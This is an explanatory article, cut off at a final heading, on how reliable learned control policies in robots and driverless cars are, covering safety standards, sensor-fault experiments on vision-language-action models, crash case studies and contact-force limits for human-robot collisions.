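# Reliability of learned control in robots and vehicles

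## What a learned controller does and how reliability is measured

Learned control is the use of trained models, usually neural networks, to move robots and vehicles. Engineers train a network on recorded or simulated experience instead of writing out a response to each situation, and the network then computes the next movement from sensor measurements. Roboticists call this network a policy. Policies drive cars and lorries, move robot arms and keep walking robots upright. Because their output is physical movement, a wrong movement can hurt somebody before a person has time to step in. Reliability depends on how often the policy goes wrong and how often that creates danger, and these two rates can differ greatly.

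### The control loop

A policy works inside a loop that repeats many times a second. Sensors measure the machine and its surroundings, a model selects an action, a controller computes motor commands, the motors move the body, and the sensors measure the result. *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robotics, describes this cycle (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026).

When a robot arm reaches for a mug, its cameras record the table and encoders measure the angle of each joint. The software uses those angles to calculate how fast each joint is turning. Engineers call this measurement of the robot's own body proprioception. The policy takes in the images and joint readings and outputs a target, such as a set of joint angles or a movement of the gripper two centimetres to the left.

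A much simpler program, the low-level controller, turns that target into torque at the motors. A common version behaves like a spring with a damper. In slightly simplified notation, Gao and colleagues give it as:

u = K(a − q) + B(a′ − q′) + f

Here u is the torque the motor should produce, a is the target angle of a joint, q is the measured angle, and a′ and q′ are the corresponding velocities. K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring, B is the damping, and f is an extra torque that cancels gravity or friction. If a joint lags its target by 0.1 radians, about six degrees, and the stiffness is 100 newton metres per radian, the spring term adds 10 newton metres. The torque grows with the error, so a stiff controller pushes harder when an obstacle, possibly a person, holds the arm back.

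The low-level controller has no information about the task, so it tracks a wrong target as closely as a right one. Gao and colleagues likewise point out that feedback control corrects errors in tracking and contact but cannot repair a mistake about what the robot should be doing. Testing the motor controller therefore provides little evidence about the reliability of the policy above it.

### How often the policy runs

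The layers of the loop run at different speeds. *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (2026) puts most policies built on large pretrained models at 3 to 10 runs a second (3–10 Hz), while industrial robot controllers need input at 500 Hz or more. Reacting to a bump or a moving object requires 20 to 50 Hz, according to *Leap-VLA* (2026).

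Engineers often have the network output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the robot carries out in order, so that the network can run less often than the robot needs commands. In the robot experiments of *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026), for example, the policy for a UR3 industrial arm predicts 25 actions for each second of movement. Software divides each 40-millisecond action into five smaller steps, so the arm's own controller receives 125 steps a second. The arm finishes the chunk before the network runs again.

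The number of commands per second thus overstates how often the robot uses new observations. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark that uses a simulated arm, one policy supplies an action every 50 milliseconds, but its network runs only once per eight actions, or every 400 milliseconds. In a replay of one set of eight actions, the gripper moved 4.8 centimetres. When the same actions ran at 5 Hz, each had four times as long to take effect, and the gripper moved 17.4 centimetres over 1.6 seconds based on a single set of observations.

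Real arms have similar gaps between updates. π0, a well-known policy for robot arms, predicts 50 actions at a time. Gao and colleagues report that the robot carries out 16 of them at 20 Hz, or 25 at 50 Hz, before the network computes a new set, so updates are 0.8 or 0.5 seconds apart. The low-level controller keeps correcting the joints during that time. But if someone reaches into the arm's path, the arm continues its planned movement until the next update unless a separate safeguard stops it.

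### Which layers are learned, and how

In a robot arm the policy is usually learned and the low-level controller is conventional. Most arm policies come from imitation learning. People steer the robot through a task many times, often by remote control, and training adjusts the network until it reproduces what they did. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, state the quantity that training minimises, which for a single demonstration comes to:

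L = −Σ log π(a | o, l)

The sum runs over every moment of the demonstration, and π(a | o, l) is the probability that the policy assigns to the demonstrator's action a, given the observations so far, o, and the instruction, l. Training raises that probability. The formula doesn't measure consequences, so a deviation that spills some water can receive the same penalty as one that strikes a hand.

Many of these policies are now vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Li and colleagues describe a VLA as an encoder that processes the images, a language model that combines them with the instruction, and a decoder that produces the actions. Developers first train the encoder and language model on images and text from the internet, then fine-tune the whole model on robot demonstrations. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters,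 was fine-tuned on 970,000 demonstrations. The internet training helps a VLA handle objects and requests that are not in the robot data. Some designs use two learned networks. *NebulaVLA* (2026) has one that plans at about 10 Hz and another that produces the movements at about 20 Hz.

Walking robots often use learning at a lower level of control, usually through reinforcement learning in simulation, where falls do no damage. The policy tries out movements, receives a numerical reward for walking well, and is adjusted to favour movements that earn more reward. Since no simulator matches reality exactly, engineers randomly vary its friction, masses and delays so that the real world resembles one more variation. Gao and colleagues describe a policy for the A1, a four-legged robot, that sends joint targets to a conventional spring-and-damper controller at 100 Hz. A second network uses recent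 movements to estimate current conditions, such as the terrain or the load the robot is carrying.

Some developers also replace the layer beneath with a learned one. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid robot with three learned layers: a slow one that interprets the scene and the instruction, one that outputs joint targets for the whole body at 200 Hz, and a small network that handles balance and contact at 1,000 Hz. Figure says that it trained the balance network entirely in simulation and that the network replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code. With a learned layer this close to the motors, there is little conventional software to catch a network's error before it affects the robot's movement.

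The role of learned control varies more in driverless cars. In a modular design, learned networks detect other road users and predict their movements, and a separate planner, which may be partly handwritten, chooses the path. In end-to-end driving, one trained system turns sensor data into a planned path, and Li and colleagues note that developers are now building VLAs for this. Conventional controllers usually still convert the path into steering, braking and acceleration.

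### Failure, hazard and harm

Task success is a poor measure of safety. A robot can miss a mug without endangering anyone, or put it in exactly the right place while its elbow sweeps through the spot where someone is standing. Gao and colleagues point out that a simple pass or fail can hide excessive force. They also cite experiments in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks, in which policies trained only for reward earned high scores while breaking the safety limits.

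Safety engineers also distinguish a hazard, which is a state that can injure someone, from harm, which is the injury itself. Hazards include a robot arm moving fast beside a worker, a heavy box slipping from a gripper and a lorry stopped in a live traffic lane. A dangerous failure is one that creates a hazard, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Dropping a heavy box in an empty aisle should therefore count as a dangerous failure, just as it would if people were nearby.

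Gao and colleagues define risk by the likelihood and severity of harm, and machine-safety practice also considers the chance that the person can avoid it. A worker has time to pull a hand away from a slow arm in plain view, but not from the same arm arriving quickly from behind, even if it fails no more often and hits no harder. Engineers can therefore make a machine safer without improving its policy, for instance by slowing it down.

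### Units and targets

Robotics researchers mostly report success per task, while safety engineers count dangerous failures per hour. For vehicles, the natural unit is often the mile. The same result can look better or worse depending on the unit. Gao and colleagues describe AutoEval, an automated test station where one robot cell ran about 850 drawer-opening and closing trials a day and needed three human interventions in 24 hours. That is one intervention every eight hours, or roughly one per 280 trials. A 90% success rate with second attempts allowed is also a weaker result than 90% on the first attempt.

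A demonstration can't establish a success rate unless the number of attempts is known. Figure's film of Helix 02 shows a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes, performing 61 separate actions without human help. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* pointed out that there were no data on error rates or on how many attempts the footage took.

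The strictest numerical targets come from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with control systems whose failure can injure people. Each safety function has its own target, such as the one for a light curtain that stops a robot arm when someone reaches in. Two standards cover machinery, and manufacturers can use either, as the German industry association ZVEI explains. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level, from a (the weakest) to e. IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels, or SILs. Both standards use the same measure, which Lundteigen (2026) defines in *Machine Safety* as the average frequency of dangerous failures over a given time, measured in hours.

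Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* gives level d as a rate of at least one dangerous failure per 10 million hours and less than one per million hours. An online summary of the other standard, *IEC 62061:2021*, gives the same range for SIL 2 and calls it the most common target for industrial machinery. Even level a, the weakest, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours, according to the component maker IDEC.

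A machine at the weak end of level d, running day and night, would have one dangerous failure about every 114 years, and a thousand such machines would have one roughly every six weeks. For a vehicle that averages 30 miles an hour, the same rate means one dangerous failure every 30 million miles.

These targets apply to the safety function (the light curtain and the circuit behind it), not to the whole robot. Engineers calculate them largely from hardware data, such as the number of cycles before a tenth of a batch of switches wears out. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026) adds more exact methods for one-channel and two-channel circuits. A neural network fails when an input leads it to a bad output, not through wear, and no component catalogue lists how often that will happen. Level d is still a useful benchmark for a policy whose commands reach the motors directly, though proving such a low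 failure rate by trials alone would take an enormous number of trials.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a policy issues 10 commands a second, or 36,000 an hour, and one in a million is anomalous. It would then issue an anomalous command about every 28 hours, a rate of 0.036 an hour. For the policy to stay below one dangerous failure in a million hours, fewer than one in 36,000 of those anomalies could be dangerous. If every anomaly were dangerous, fewer than one command in 36 billion could be anomalous.

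This average doesn't show whether errors are isolated or consecutive. A single bad command may have little effect, because the next one comes a tenth of a second later, when the arm has barely moved. But a blinded camera could cause fifty bad commands in a row, and five seconds of wrong movement is much more serious than fifty brief errors spread over two months.

Suppose a robot succeeds at 99% of its tasks and attempts 60 an hour. It fails 0.6 times an hour, or once every 100 minutes. Whether that is acceptable depends almost entirely on what happens when it fails. If one in a hundred failures is dangerous, the robot creates a hazard about every 167 hours, or roughly once a month on a 40-hour week. The robot would meet the level d limit only if fewer than one in 600,000 failures were dangerous.

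Better task performance helps, but slowly. At 99.9% success, at most one failure in 60,000 could be dangerous. If one failure in a hundred were still dangerous, the robot would need to succeed at more than 99.9998% of its tasks. The calculation also omits cases like the sweeping elbow, where the robot endangers someone while completing its task, because these do not count as failures.

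## How a learned controller comes to issue a dangerous command

A neural network returns an output for any input of the right size. If a policy receives an all-black image, or joint readings from a robot hanging in mid-air, it still computes a joint target, and the low-level controller still tracks it. Unless engineers add a separate check, nothing in the loop reports that the input made no sense. A network can therefore issue a dangerous command even when it is running as built and the hardware is working properly. Finding the cause requires checking which inputs the network received and when it received them.

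### Situations outside the training data

Training shapes a policy's output only for situations that resemble its training data. Engineers call any other input out-of-distribution. The policy responds to such inputs by extrapolating, and nobody has checked the result. Extrapolation often works. For example, an arm trained on red cups can usually pick up a blue one. But extrapolation can also turn a correction that was safe in training into a violent movement.

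That may be what happened to a humanoid robot in July 2025. A widely shared video shows a Unitree H1, about 1.8 metres tall and weighing 47 kilograms, hanging from a crane and thrashing until the apparatus crashes to the ground, narrowly missing the technicians. Its operator, Cix Liv of the robot-combat company REK, later blamed human error: "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground." Ngo (2025) reported the remark in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, and noted that nobody had independently verified the clip and that some viewers thought it was a publicity stunt.

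If Liv's account is right, ordinary feedback control offers an explanation. A full-body policy keeps a robot upright by pushing against the floor. Suppose the torso tips forward four degrees. The sensors measure the tilt, the policy outputs new joint targets, the toes press harder on the floor, and the floor's reaction force tips the torso back. The next measurement shows a smaller tilt, so the next correction is smaller.

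When a legged robot hangs from a crane, its feet have nothing to push against. Joint targets that would correct its tilt on the ground instead swing its legs, which turns the torso the opposite way, and the crane's strap adds more swing. The measured tilt may stay the same or grow, and if it grows, a policy that learned to correct larger tilts more strongly will command a larger movement. Five corrections that each halve the tilt would reduce four degrees to an eighth of a degree, while five that each increase it by half would raise it to about thirty degrees. The legs also move faster than they would on the ground, because torque meant to support the whole robot is now accelerating a single limb.

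This explanation does not come from an investigation, and only the robot's logs could show whether its tilt readings drove the thrashing. An earlier clip, from May 2025, shows what appears to be another H1 flailing while tethered by the head. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* repeated a YouTube channel's similar suggestion that the tether had disturbed the robot's balance and triggered corrections for a fall that wasn't happening. Unitree had not confirmed this.

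A person can see at a glance that a robot is dangling from a crane, but the policy receives only numbers. At the start, each joint angle and velocity may be well within its normal range. The body responds abnormally to commands, but this becomes apparent only after the robot has started to move.

### Missing and outdated images

Wrong sensor data can mislead a policy even in familiar surroundings. A worker's hand over the lens or a lighting failure can turn a camera image black, and a communication fault can leave the policy receiving the same old frame repeatedly. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) compared these two faults in two VLAs, π0.5 (a later model in the π0 family) and NVIDIA's GR00T.

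Most of the tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. One camera viewed the whole scene and another sat on the arm's wrist. The researchers made one camera fail at a time by replacing its image with a black frame or repeating the frame from when the fault began. They also trained separate versions of each model with and without proprioception.

Across 450 attempts per condition, with proprioception and no fault, π0.5 succeeded 93.1% of the time and GR00T 98.7%. Blacking out the scene camera cut success to 28.9% for π0.5 and 51.6% for GR00T, and blacking out the wrist camera cut it to 13.1% and 12.2%. Freezing a camera's image reduced success further, to 5.8% and 9.3% for the scene camera and to 3.6% and zero for the wrist camera.

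The researchers then measured what the arm physically did on one group of tasks, with 150 attempts per condition. The table gives percentages of attempts for the models with proprioception when the fault was present from the start. "High force" means a contact force above 100 newtons, roughly the weight of ten kilograms, for at least five consecutive readings (a quarter of a second). "Overspeed" means at least one joint exceeded the manufacturer's speed limit.

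| Camera fault | π0.5: success | π0.5: high force | π0.5: overspeed | GR00T: success | GR00T: high force | GR00T: overspeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Scene black | 23.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 44.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Scene frozen | 2.7 | 36.7 | 85.3 | 7.3 | 16.0 | 60.0 |
| Wrist black | 21.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Wrist frozen | 0.0 | 36.0 | 38.0 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 82.0 |

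The central finding is that faults with similarly low success rates produced very different physical behaviour. The clearest case is GR00T with a faulty wrist camera, which succeeded in 8% of attempts when the image was black and in none when it was frozen. A joint exceeded its speed limit in 3.3% of attempts with the black image and 82% with the frozen one. The success rates for π0.5 were less similar, at 21.3% with a black wrist image and zero with a frozen one, but the physical difference was still large. With the black image, π0.5 was touching something other than its target or the table in 1.4% of time steps, and it moved another object by more than two centimetres in 5.3% of attempts. With the frozen image, those figures were 19.5% and 42.7%.

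The difference probably comes from how the policy responds to each kind of image. A frozen frame looks normal. If it shows the gripper short of a bowl, moving forward is a sensible response, and it remains the response for as long as the frame stays the same. Suh and colleagues found that during the first second after the wrist camera froze, the arm's commands pointed in almost exactly the same direction as in a normal run. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds in, the two directions were almost unrelated. A black image changed the commands sooner, but it also made them smaller. When the scene camera went black, the average size of π0.5's movement commands fell from 0.76 to 0.58, in the model's own units. Suh and colleagues suggest that this reduced movement may have limited contact with other objects.

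The force figures come from a simulator and include the robot pressing against itself as well as against objects, so they don't measure the force on a person. Readings taken 20 times a second can also miss a short peak.

Dropped objects followed a different pattern. To measure them, the researchers introduced the fault after the gripper had closed. With a faulty wrist camera, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of attempts when the image was black and 2.0% when it was frozen, while GR00T dropped it in 6.7% and 4.0%. With a faulty scene camera, both models dropped the object more often when the image was frozen: π0.5 in 2.0% of attempts with a black image and 5.3% with a frozen one, and GR00T in 2.7% and 4.7%. Each gap is three to five attempts out of 150, and the researchers' uncertainty ranges for the wrist camera gaps touch or include zero.

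Without proprioception (joint readings), π0.5 dropped the object in 28.7% of attempts and GR00T in 42.7% when the wrist camera was black, compared with 6.7% for both when it was frozen. Proprioception reduced overspeed when the wrist camera was black from the start. GR00T exceeded a speed limit in 18% of attempts without it and 3.3% with it. But when the wrist camera was frozen, π0.5 made unintended contact in more time steps with proprioception (19.5%) than without it (12.6%).

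To find out which parts of the image mattered, the researchers erased selected items from one camera's view while leaving the simulated physics unchanged. When they hid most of the arm and gripper from the scene camera, π0.5 succeeded in 18.7% of attempts without proprioception and 63.3% with it, so joint readings can partly replace a view of the robot. When they erased the objects from the wrist camera's view, success fell to 2.7% for π0.5 and zero for GR00T, with or without proprioception. The scene camera still showed every object, so a second camera does not necessarily compensate for what the first one misses.

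Suh and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on a real WidowX arm, running π0.5 ten times per condition on the task of putting a block in a bowl. With proprioception (joint readings), it succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras, nine with a black scene camera, five with a frozen scene camera and none with a black or frozen wrist camera. Two of the nine successes with the black scene camera involved contact with something other than the target. Without proprioception, it failed every trial with either scene-camera fault. With a black wrist camera, it failed every trial with or without joint readings, but the readings still affected how the arm moved. The median closest approach to a joint limit was 0.167 radians (about ten degrees) with them and 0.007 radians (less than half a degree) without. In simulation, frozen cameras had driven the joints towards their limits. The real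 arm did not consistently show this effect, and its controller restricted the size of each movement. Ten trials per condition are enough to confirm that wrist-camera faults are serious, but too few to estimate success rates precisely.

Two attempted remedies had side effects. The first was to train π0.5 with black images in a fifth of its samples, which raised success with a frozen scene camera from 2.7% to 53%. In a version without proprioception, similar training for the wrist camera reduced overspeed when that camera froze but raised unintended contact from 5.9% to 10% of time steps. The second remedy replaced the faulty camera's data inside the model with an average taken from normal images. When the scene camera's image was black, this raised π0.5's success from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of attempts that disturbed another object rose from 6.7% to 13.3%. The arm completed more tasks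 partly by moving more, still without a current view of the scene.

### Small errors that compound

A policy can also go wrong when the sensors work and the task is familiar. In imitation learning, the network trains on demonstrations by a skilled person, who rarely drifts far off course, so the training data contains few examples of getting back on course. Once the policy makes a small mistake, the robot is in a slightly unfamiliar position, where another mistake is more likely.

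Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a limit on the damage in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Their result is:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Suppose each step of a task carries a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible), and a policy learned from a demonstrator has a fixed probability of choosing a wrong action in the kind of situation the demonstrator would meet. The policy's expected total penalty can then exceed the demonstrator's by an amount that grows with the square of the number of steps.

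The square comes from adding up the steps that each mistake can ruin. In the worst case the robot never recovers, so a mistake at the first step ruins all T steps, a mistake at the second ruins T − 1, and so on. The expected number of ruined steps is then at most ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), which is roughly T²ε/2.

If a policy chooses wrongly once in a thousand steps, a robot that recovers from each mistake at once can expect 0.1 bad steps in a task of 100 steps (ten seconds at 10 Hz). A robot that never recovers can expect up to about 5. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises these figures to 0.2 and about 20, even though the chance of a mistake in a familiar situation stays the same.

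*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) likewise attributes the squared growth to the learner's inability to recover after a mistake. It also proves that, without further assumptions, no learning algorithm can avoid this growth on every task. The proof concerns the hardest tasks, and many real ones allow recovery from small errors. For example, a gripper that drifts a few millimetres on its way to a mug can still line up when it gets there.

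For robots, whose joint targets can take any value in a range, errors can grow faster than the squared bound. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of imitation methods, errors on some continuous tasks grow exponentially with task length. Even infinitely long demonstrations don't remove the problem. If a deviation grows by 10% at each step, an arm that is one millimetre off course will be about 11 millimetres off after 25 steps and 117 after 50, which takes five seconds at 10 Hz. As with the squared bound, the proof shows that such tasks exist, but not how common they are.

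*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) takes this result to mean that a better training procedure alone cannot solve the problem, and studies two other changes. Exploratory data collection moves the robot off the ideal path while a person is demonstrating, so that the recordings include recoveries. Action chunking has the network choose several actions at a time, which gives it fewer chances to respond to its own error with another, but the robot then spends longer acting on old observations.

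Because errors compound, error rates measured on recorded demonstrations also underestimate those in operation. Developers can replay the recordings, compare the policy's choices with the person's and get a very small ε. In operation, the policy's earlier mistakes determine where the robot is, and the error rate in those situations may be much higher. Wrong commands then tend to come in runs, which are more dangerous than isolated errors.

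### Losing track of what is no longer visible

A policy whose only input is the current image always responds to the same image in the same way. Two seconds after a police officer signals "stop", a lorry may be hiding the officer, and the junction can look just like an empty one. A human driver remembers the officer, but a policy can take the signal into account only if its developers feed it earlier images or have the software store the signal. The VLAs in the camera-fault experiment received only the instruction, the latest images and, in some versions, the current joint readings.

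Driverless cars usually keep a record of the objects around them, but their developers must decide what goes into it and how long it lasts. On 8 May 2026 a robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, collided with another vehicle at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. Waymo described the crash in recall filing 26E087000 to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. According to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an officer signalled the car to stop and it stopped fully at the line, but cross-traffic then blocked its view of the officer. When the junction appeared clear, the car drove in and collided with a vehicle emerging from behind a large obstruction.

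TecnoAndroid and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* both infer from the filing that the system kept no memory of the officer's gesture. That is the natural reading, but the car may instead have stored the signal and discarded it too soon, or the planner may have given it less weight than the apparently clear road. Any of these would have produced the same movement.

Waymo corrected the behaviour with a software update, which it finished installing on 6 November (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). This recall and another that Waymo filed the same day over closed freeway lanes both appear to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo had already issued a recall in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus moved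 off while its lights were still flashing (NHTSA, 2025, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*).

A much earlier crash involved a different kind of memory loss. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as an automated car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian.

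Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but because the software kept disregarding her earlier positions, it treated her at times as stationary and at times as a cyclist travelling along the neighbouring lane. The sensors detected her throughout, but the information that would have shown her path was lost between detection and planning.

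About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software detected that she was in the car's path and that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed the system to hold back braking for one second in such emergencies, so that false alarms would not cause sudden hard braking. The NTSB calls this delay action suppression. By the time this delay ended, even full braking could not have prevented the collision, and for that case Uber had designed the system only to slow the car gradually and sound a warning to the operator.

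Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while its system was driving. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. The suppressed braking was therefore one of several factors. It came from a deliberate, handwritten rule and not a learned behaviour, so replacing a network with conventional code doesn't by itself remove this kind of failure.

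### Late commands and abrupt changes

A rule suppressed the Volvo's braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 18 metres. Learned policies can cause delays even without such a rule, because a large network takes time to run. If a robot arm moves at one metre a second and its network takes a tenth of a second to process an image, the arm moves ten centimetres before the command is ready. The command may then be wrong for the arm's new position.

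Action chunks add to the delay. An arm moving at half a metre a second covers 40 centimetres in the 0.8 seconds that π0 can go between updates. Each action in the chunk may be a good response to the scene as it was when the chunk began, but the scene can change before the arm carries the action out.

The join between two chunks can also be dangerous. Suppose an arm can pass a cup on either side. One chunk takes it to the left, and the next, computed from a slightly different image, takes it to the right, so the joint target jumps. In a joint with a stiffness of 100 newton metres per radian, a jump of 0.3 radians makes the spring term in the low-level controller add 30 newton metres of torque at once. Blending the chunks softens the jolt, but the average of the two paths may lead straight into the cup.

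The way a policy generates its actions affects how it fails. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, recorded the commands of three policies in simulation while developing a way to monitor them. Two of them, VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy, had to push a T-shaped block into place. VQ-BeT chooses from a learned set of separate movement codes, so its output can jump when it switches codes. Diffusion Policy starts from random numbers and refines them in stages into a smooth movement.

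In 200 attempts each, VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy succeeded about equally often, 56.5% and 58% of the time, but they moved quite differently. VQ-BeT's jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was 2.7 times as high, and in a matching set of 200 attempts it broke the experiment's speed limit 1,847 times, against 772 for Diffusion Policy. Gupta describes VQ-BeT as failing with jerky, oscillating motion and Diffusion Policy as failing with smooth motion that stalls. The evidence that Diffusion Policy fails by stalling is thin. It had 117 stalled steps to VQ-BeT's one, but they were no more typical of its failed attempts than of its successful ones.

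The third policy, ACT, controlled a simulated two-armed robot that had to pass a cube from one arm to the other. Its movements were smooth within each chunk and rougher where chunks met. It failed in 19 of 50 attempts, but it exceeded the speed limit about as often in successful attempts as in failed ones. Gupta attributes the failures mostly to wrong actions that looked physically normal. For all three policies, failed attempts contained more reversals of direction than successful ones, as if the arm kept starting one movement and switching to another.

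ACT performed a different task from the other two, so its results can't be attributed to its design alone. Gupta also did not test physical robots, π0 or OpenVLA. But any of these designs could plausibly fail by moving a robot smoothly and at moderate speed towards the wrong place, and a speed limit would not catch that.

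## How a wrong movement injures people, and what a load adds

A wrong command injures a person only through contact. The same wrong joint target can cause a bruise or a crushed hand, depending on how fast the machine is moving, how much mass is behind the contact and whether the person can get out of the way. A load adds to that mass, and often changes the shape of whatever hits the person and the distance the machine needs to stop.

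### Impact, clamping, falls and drops

In an impact, the machine strikes a body part that is free to move. The force peaks within a fraction of a second and the body part recoils. In clamping, the machine presses the body part against something solid, such as a hand against a table, and the body part cannot recoil. ISO, the international standards body, calls an impact a transient contact and clamping a quasi-static contact in ISO/TS 15066, its 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people.

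A collision usually begins with a brief blow and continues as a slower contact, in which the arm either pushes the person along or crushes them against something (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*). The crushing force can grow after the first touch, as the joint falls further behind its target. Suppose the joint's stiffness is 100 newton metres per radian and the policy has set a target 0.7 radians (40 degrees) beyond the trapped hand. The joint then produces a torque of 70 newton metres, which is a steady force of 140 newtons at half a metre from the joint. That equals the ISO/TS 15066 limit for a clamped hand, and the force continues until the target changes or something stops the motors.

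A machine can injure someone just by falling on them. If the 47-kilogram Unitree H1 toppled stiffly about its feet like a uniform rod, it would release about 415 joules, and its head would reach the floor at 7.3 metres a second (16 mph). Only part of that energy would go into a person underneath, but the limit for a blow to the chest is less than 2 joules in the contact model described below.

The fourth way a wrong movement can injure someone is by dropping an object. If a 10-kilogram box slips from a gripper one metre up, no later command from the policy can affect it, and it lands at 4.4 metres a second with 98 joules of energy.

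### The contact model

Engineers calculate a safe speed for impacts with a simple model from ISO/TS 15066. The revised standard for industrial robot systems, ISO 10218-2:2025, now contains the same method in an annex, and Zanella and colleagues say the limits there are unchanged. The model replaces the robot and the body part with two masses and puts a spring between them to represent the flesh. It uses these quantities:

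- m_R, the robot's effective mass, meaning the mass it brings to the collision at the point of contact
- m_H, the effective mass of the body part
- k, the stiffness of the tissue
- v, the speed at which the two approach each other
- F_max, the largest force allowed on that body part
- M, the mass of all the robot's moving parts
- m_L, the mass of the load, including the gripper or other tool

Just before contact, the robot has kinetic energy ½m_R v² and the body part is at rest. The spring then slows the robot and speeds up the body part until both move at the same speed. Conservation of momentum gives that speed as m_R v / (m_R + m_H). At this moment the spring is at its shortest and the force is at its peak. The two masses together now have less kinetic energy than the robot brought, and the difference, which has gone into the spring, works out as:

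½μv², where μ = 1/(1/m_H + 1/m_R)

Physicists call μ the reduced mass. It is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. A spring under a force F stores F²/2k, so setting the stored energy equal to the amount at the force limit gives the highest permitted speed:

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

Zanella and colleagues show that when a robot hits a body part, the force peaks before any rebound. The derivation therefore does not need the assumption, made in some earlier ones, that the two stick together after the blow.

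The remaining quantity is the robot's effective mass, for which the specification uses a rough rule:

m_R = M/2 + m_L

A robot's effective mass includes only half of its own moving mass, because the parts near its base move slowly. It includes the full mass of the load, because the load sits at the fast-moving end of the arm. Each kilogram of load therefore adds as much effective mass as two kilograms of arm.

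### What ten kilograms changes

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's body data, which give the chest an effective mass of 40 kilograms, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and a force limit of 140 newtons in clamping. The specification doubles that limit to 280 newtons for a blow from which the person can recoil.

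An arm with 30 kilograms of moving parts and a gripper of negligible mass has an effective mass of 15 kilograms when empty. The reduced mass for a blow to the chest is 1/(1/40 + 1/15), or 10.9 kilograms. With a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, the permitted speed is 280/√(10.9 × 25,000), or 0.54 metres a second. A 10-kilogram load raises the robot's effective mass to 25 kilograms and the reduced mass to 15.4 kilograms, which lowers the permitted speed to 0.45 metres a second.

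The table repeats the calculation for other contacts. For the clamped cases, it treats the body part as immovable.

| Contact | Force limit (N) | Speed with no load (m/s) | Speed with 10 kg (m/s) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to recoil | 280 | 0.54 | 0.45 | −16% |
| Hand, free to recoil | 280 | 1.35 | 1.34 | −1% |
| Face, free to recoil | 65 | 0.13 | 0.12 | −5% |
| Chest, clamped | 140 | 0.23 | 0.18 | −23% |
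| Hand, clamped | 140 | 0.13 | 0.10 | −23% |

A load in the gripper makes almost no difference when the arm hits a free hand, because the hand is so light. Its effective mass is 0.6 kilograms, and even an empty arm outweighs it 25 times. The hand flies off at close to the arm's speed with or without the load, which raises the reduced mass of the arm and hand only from 0.577 to 0.586 kilograms. If the hand is pressed against a table, the flesh has to absorb all of the arm's energy, and at a given speed each kilogram in the gripper adds to that energy.

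The permitted speed for a free hand can therefore be misleading if a surface is close behind it. At that speed the empty arm carries about 14 joules and the loaded arm about 22, while the hand's tissue can absorb only half a joule before the force exceeds its limit. Most of the energy stays in the arm when the hand recoils, so if a shelf ten centimetres away stops the hand, the arm can trap it there with most of that energy left.

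The standard's treatment of clamping is disputed. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for clamping but does not treat the body part as immovable. With the hand's usual mass of 0.6 kilograms in the formula, the example arm could move at 0.67 metres a second, with or without its load. Treating the hand as immovable reduces this to 0.13 metres a second empty and 0.10 loaded, so the usual formula misses the load's effect during clamping, when it matters most. Zanella and colleagues recommend the stricter version wherever clamping is possible, and the physics supports them, since a trapped hand cannot recoil.

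*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a simpler rule in the final draft of ISO 10218-2, a reduced-speed mode in which any contact below 0.25 metres a second counts as safe, whatever load the arm carries. At that speed, the stricter model predicts a force on a clamped hand of 265 newtons for the empty arm and 342 newtons for the loaded one, both well above the 140-newton limit. The model may overstate the force, since it assumes that only the flesh slows the arm.

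### What the limits measure
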